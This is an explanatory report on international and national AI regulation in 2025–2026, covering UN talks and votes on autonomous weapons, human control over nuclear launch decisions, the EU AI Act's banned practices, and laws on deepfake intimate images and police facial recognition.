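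The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Governments commented on it a few days later at a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' record of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an automatic transcript with no official status.

The report characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them and requires "control and human judgment" in their use. It also lists ways to reduce risks and says people remain accountable for what the weapons do. The American delegate praised the characterisation as flexible and clear.

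Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. Ireland listed some of the losses, including requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, that people be able to trace what a weapon did, and that lawyers review a weapon again after it is modified. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC's two proposed prohibitions were also missing. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

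Delegations disagreed on whether the text had kept the two tiers. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba regretted their removal and Brazil said the language on prohibitions had been diluted. Delegations may have reached consensus on the text partly because it left the main question open.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, and no state can veto them.

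| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change was by the United States, which supported the first two resolutions and has opposed the last two. India voted against them in 2023 but has not done so since. Israel and North Korea abstained in 2023 and now vote against. China abstained in both 2023 and 2026.

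The resolutions also changed. The first expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, so a state could have changed its vote without changing its position. But the American position probably did change. In December 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI that mainly arranged informal discussions, which 167 states supported, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

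Support barely fell as the resolutions became more demanding. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, although a government can vote for negotiations without intending to accept the outcome.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half of them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that the report gave members enough to negotiate a protocol within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and five years to write them, according to an NPR report relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Plans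 To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, taking part. Delegates then held most of the week's talks behind closed doors. Early on Saturday 21 November, they agreed that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, the Turkish news site Anews reported. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They will still need consensus to adopt it.

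News reports differ on who opposed binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. The Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, adds South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany. It also lists China among the states willing to support a new protocol. But NPR lists France and Germany among at least 50 states asking for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules.

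The governments' own statements in September give a more detailed picture:

| State | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand | Negotiations on a binding instrument |
| Norway, Switzerland | Negotiations aimed at binding rules, possibly with non-binding parts |
| France | Preferably negotiations, but would work toward any mandate with consensus |
| Germany | Further work on "a meaningful instrument", with no legal form stated |
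| Britain, Japan, South Korea | Further work with broad support, with no legal form stated |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with more meetings and technical subgroups |
| India | More discussion and exchanges on national practice |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Russia | More discussion, but no new restrictions |

Neither report describes France's position well. France was open to negotiations, and in November it sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. A reporter could have listed it as a supporter or an opponent, depending on whether they asked about negotiations or a fully binding treaty. Britain, Japan and South Korea may have opposed binding rules in private, as the Guardian reported, but their September statements do not show this. China's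 brief statement and its abstention in October make it hard to count China as a supporter.

Russia was the only state in the September transcript to reject new restrictions outright. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A diplomat told AFP in November that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador said "nobody's innocent", according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, so counting only open opponents probably understates the resistance.

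### Why a treaty without the major powers would be weaker

Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as they did for mines. Singapore objected in September that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have these weapons. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW.

Singapore's objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines, because a state's soldiers are safe from autonomous weapons, as from blinding lasers, only if its enemies give them up. A breakaway treaty might still restrain its members' police and exporters. It might also make the weapons less acceptable, as the mine ban did with mines for a time.

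The military value of autonomy is growing because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that needs approval for each attack is then useless, while one that can choose its own target can still attack. Armies can therefore do without autonomy in calm conditions, but much less easily in the battles they worry about most. Violations of a ban would also be hard to detect. Campaigners say that armies have already used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but experts cited by the news agency DPA said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK.

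### A promise about nuclear launch and a vote against it

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons requires states to give up much less, because they keep every warhead and lose only the option of letting a machine decide to launch. On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising to keep people involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out such decisions.

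In December 2025, all three voted against a General Assembly resolution with a similar aim. It demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China did not vote against it. The United Nations lists the other six opponents as Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

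Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covered whole systems, including the communications that carry warnings and orders. Armed forces want to automate parts of these systems. The broader scope may matter for some states, but it cannot fully explain the American, British and French votes, because their own 2022 promise was also broad.

The resolution's demand also applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states resist when others try to make it an obligation, and it came from an Assembly in which most members have no nuclear weapons. A government that makes its own promise can decide what "human control" means and need not show anyone how it keeps that promise. If it accepts the Assembly's demand, other states may ask for reports or proof the following year. Nuclear command is among the most secret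 parts of any government, so that prospect alone could be a reason to vote no.

The opponents' votes are therefore poor evidence that they plan to automate a launch. The 118 votes in favour are also poor evidence of restraint, since most of those states had no nuclear weapons to launch.

The 2024 statement probably changed little at once, because neither leader evidently wanted to hand launch decisions to AI. It could matter more if faster missiles left less time to decide and generals asked for automation to compensate. Under similar pressure, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and reportedly kept officers in a bunker as the last step before launch.

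### What "human control" leaves undefined

A person can make the final decision and still depend entirely on a machine. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because the system showed only a few missiles.

Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real (0.001 / 0.101). An officer who approved whatever the screen showed would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but would provide almost no protection. To control the decision in any useful sense, the officer would need other evidence, time to examine it and permission to disagree. Neither the 2024 statement nor the resolution's demand specifies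 any of these conditions.

The United States and China moved closer on AI in 2026, though in vague terms. After President Donald Trump met Xi in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The American side said both countries had agreed on that name, but China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not ban any use of AI.

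In November, American delegates in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the APEC summit. This went beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned nuclear weapons. But the delegates reported only a discussion and still declined to support a binding treaty, according to the Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. "Human control" of a non-nuclear weapon could mean approving each shot, supervising a group of drones and being able to stop them, or setting the targets before launch. An army that only set the targets could claim human control over a weapon that most campaigners want to ban.

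Two rivals can benefit from such exchanges without a treaty. Each can retaliate if the other breaks its word, and neither has to satisfy 126 other governments. But a new president can easily drop a spoken understanding reached by the last one.

### The practices the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these statements because it is binding law. The bans in its Article 5 have applied since February 2025:

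| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with deceptive or subliminal techniques | Applies only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Applies only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from |
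| Predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone | Police may use AI to support a judgement based on facts |
| Building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately | Covers images from the internet and security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Some labelling of lawfully acquired data |
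| Identifying people live in public places for law enforcement | Certain searches, threats and serious crimes |

A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). Neither of the military rules has such a penalty.

The drafters had to accommodate the police with exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or a victim of trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, and their country must have passed a law that allows it. In an urgent case, they can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. The ban covers only "live" identification, so police who search recorded footage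 later face weaker rules.

The ban on inferring emotions follows the same pattern. An employer may not use AI to judge from a worker's face whether she is bored, but the ban does not stop a border guard from using it on a traveller. The official reason is that workers and pupils have little power to refuse, which is also true of many travellers. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

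National governments can test these limits. In 2025, Hungary changed its law to let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Pride marches. Critics said the change broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police process the images, which people in the crowd have no way of knowing.

Enforcement is also difficult against foreign companies. Clearview AI, an American company, built a search tool from billions of faces taken from the internet. European privacy regulators have fined it tens of millions of euros under older law but have had trouble collecting the money because it has no office in the European Union.

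### Intimate images and face recognition

In July 2026 the European Union added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Act, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Act regulates suppliers and professional users of AI, while criminal law covers people who make such images at home. A separate European directive requires member states to make sharing these images a crime by June 2027.

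Many countries acted before that. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, and Australia banned sharing them. Britain banned sharing them and then, in a 2025 law, creating them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, when Congress agreed on almost nothing else about AI.

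These laws all restrict intimate images, but at different stages. A ban on publishing is the easiest to enforce, because the victim can find the image. A ban on creation can cover harm that nobody has seen yet, but the police may need to search a computer to enforce it. A ban on supplying the tool applies earliest and affects the fewest people, but it comes too late for image models that developers have already published.

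Limits on facial recognition have spread more slowly, and some have been reversed. San Francisco stopped its police from using it in 2019, and other American cities followed. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022, during a rise in violent crime. Virginia prohibited most local police use in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. China's 2025 rules forbid companies to make face scans the only way to prove identity where other ways exist. They also ban facial recognition cameras in places such as hotel rooms, but still allow facial recognition in public places for public security.

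The state's own interest seems to explain much of this difference. Police want to find suspects, but they have no use for fake sexual images of private citizens. State interest explains policy on emotion recognition less well. Police have little stake in whether a call centre measures its workers' moods, and the evidence that AI can read emotions from faces is weak, so governments should give up little by banning the practice. Yet few outside the European Union have done so.

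Differences in how visible the harm is may explain the rest. The victim of a fake image can usually show it to a legislator, and the harm is easy to understand. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. A worker whose employer uses AI to score her mood may never find out, and without complaints politicians gain little by acting.

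| Use | Value to the state | Cost of giving it up | Who notices a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack | High | Slower weapons that jamming can stop | Often nobody |
| Nuclear launch decided by AI | Very low | Almost none | Nobody outside the command |
| Live facial recognition by police | High | Fewer suspects found | People may see the camera but not the matching |
| Emotion recognition at work | Low | Low | The employer and the supplier |
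| Fake intimate images | None | Almost none | The victim and anyone who sees the image |

Visible victims help a law pass, but they do not guarantee that it works. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known website for fake sexual videos, closed in May 2025, a week after the House passed the Take It Down Act and before the president signed it. The site said a service provider had cut it off. The provider may have been responding to the coming law, bad publicity or something unrelated. The people who made the videos could also go elsewhere.
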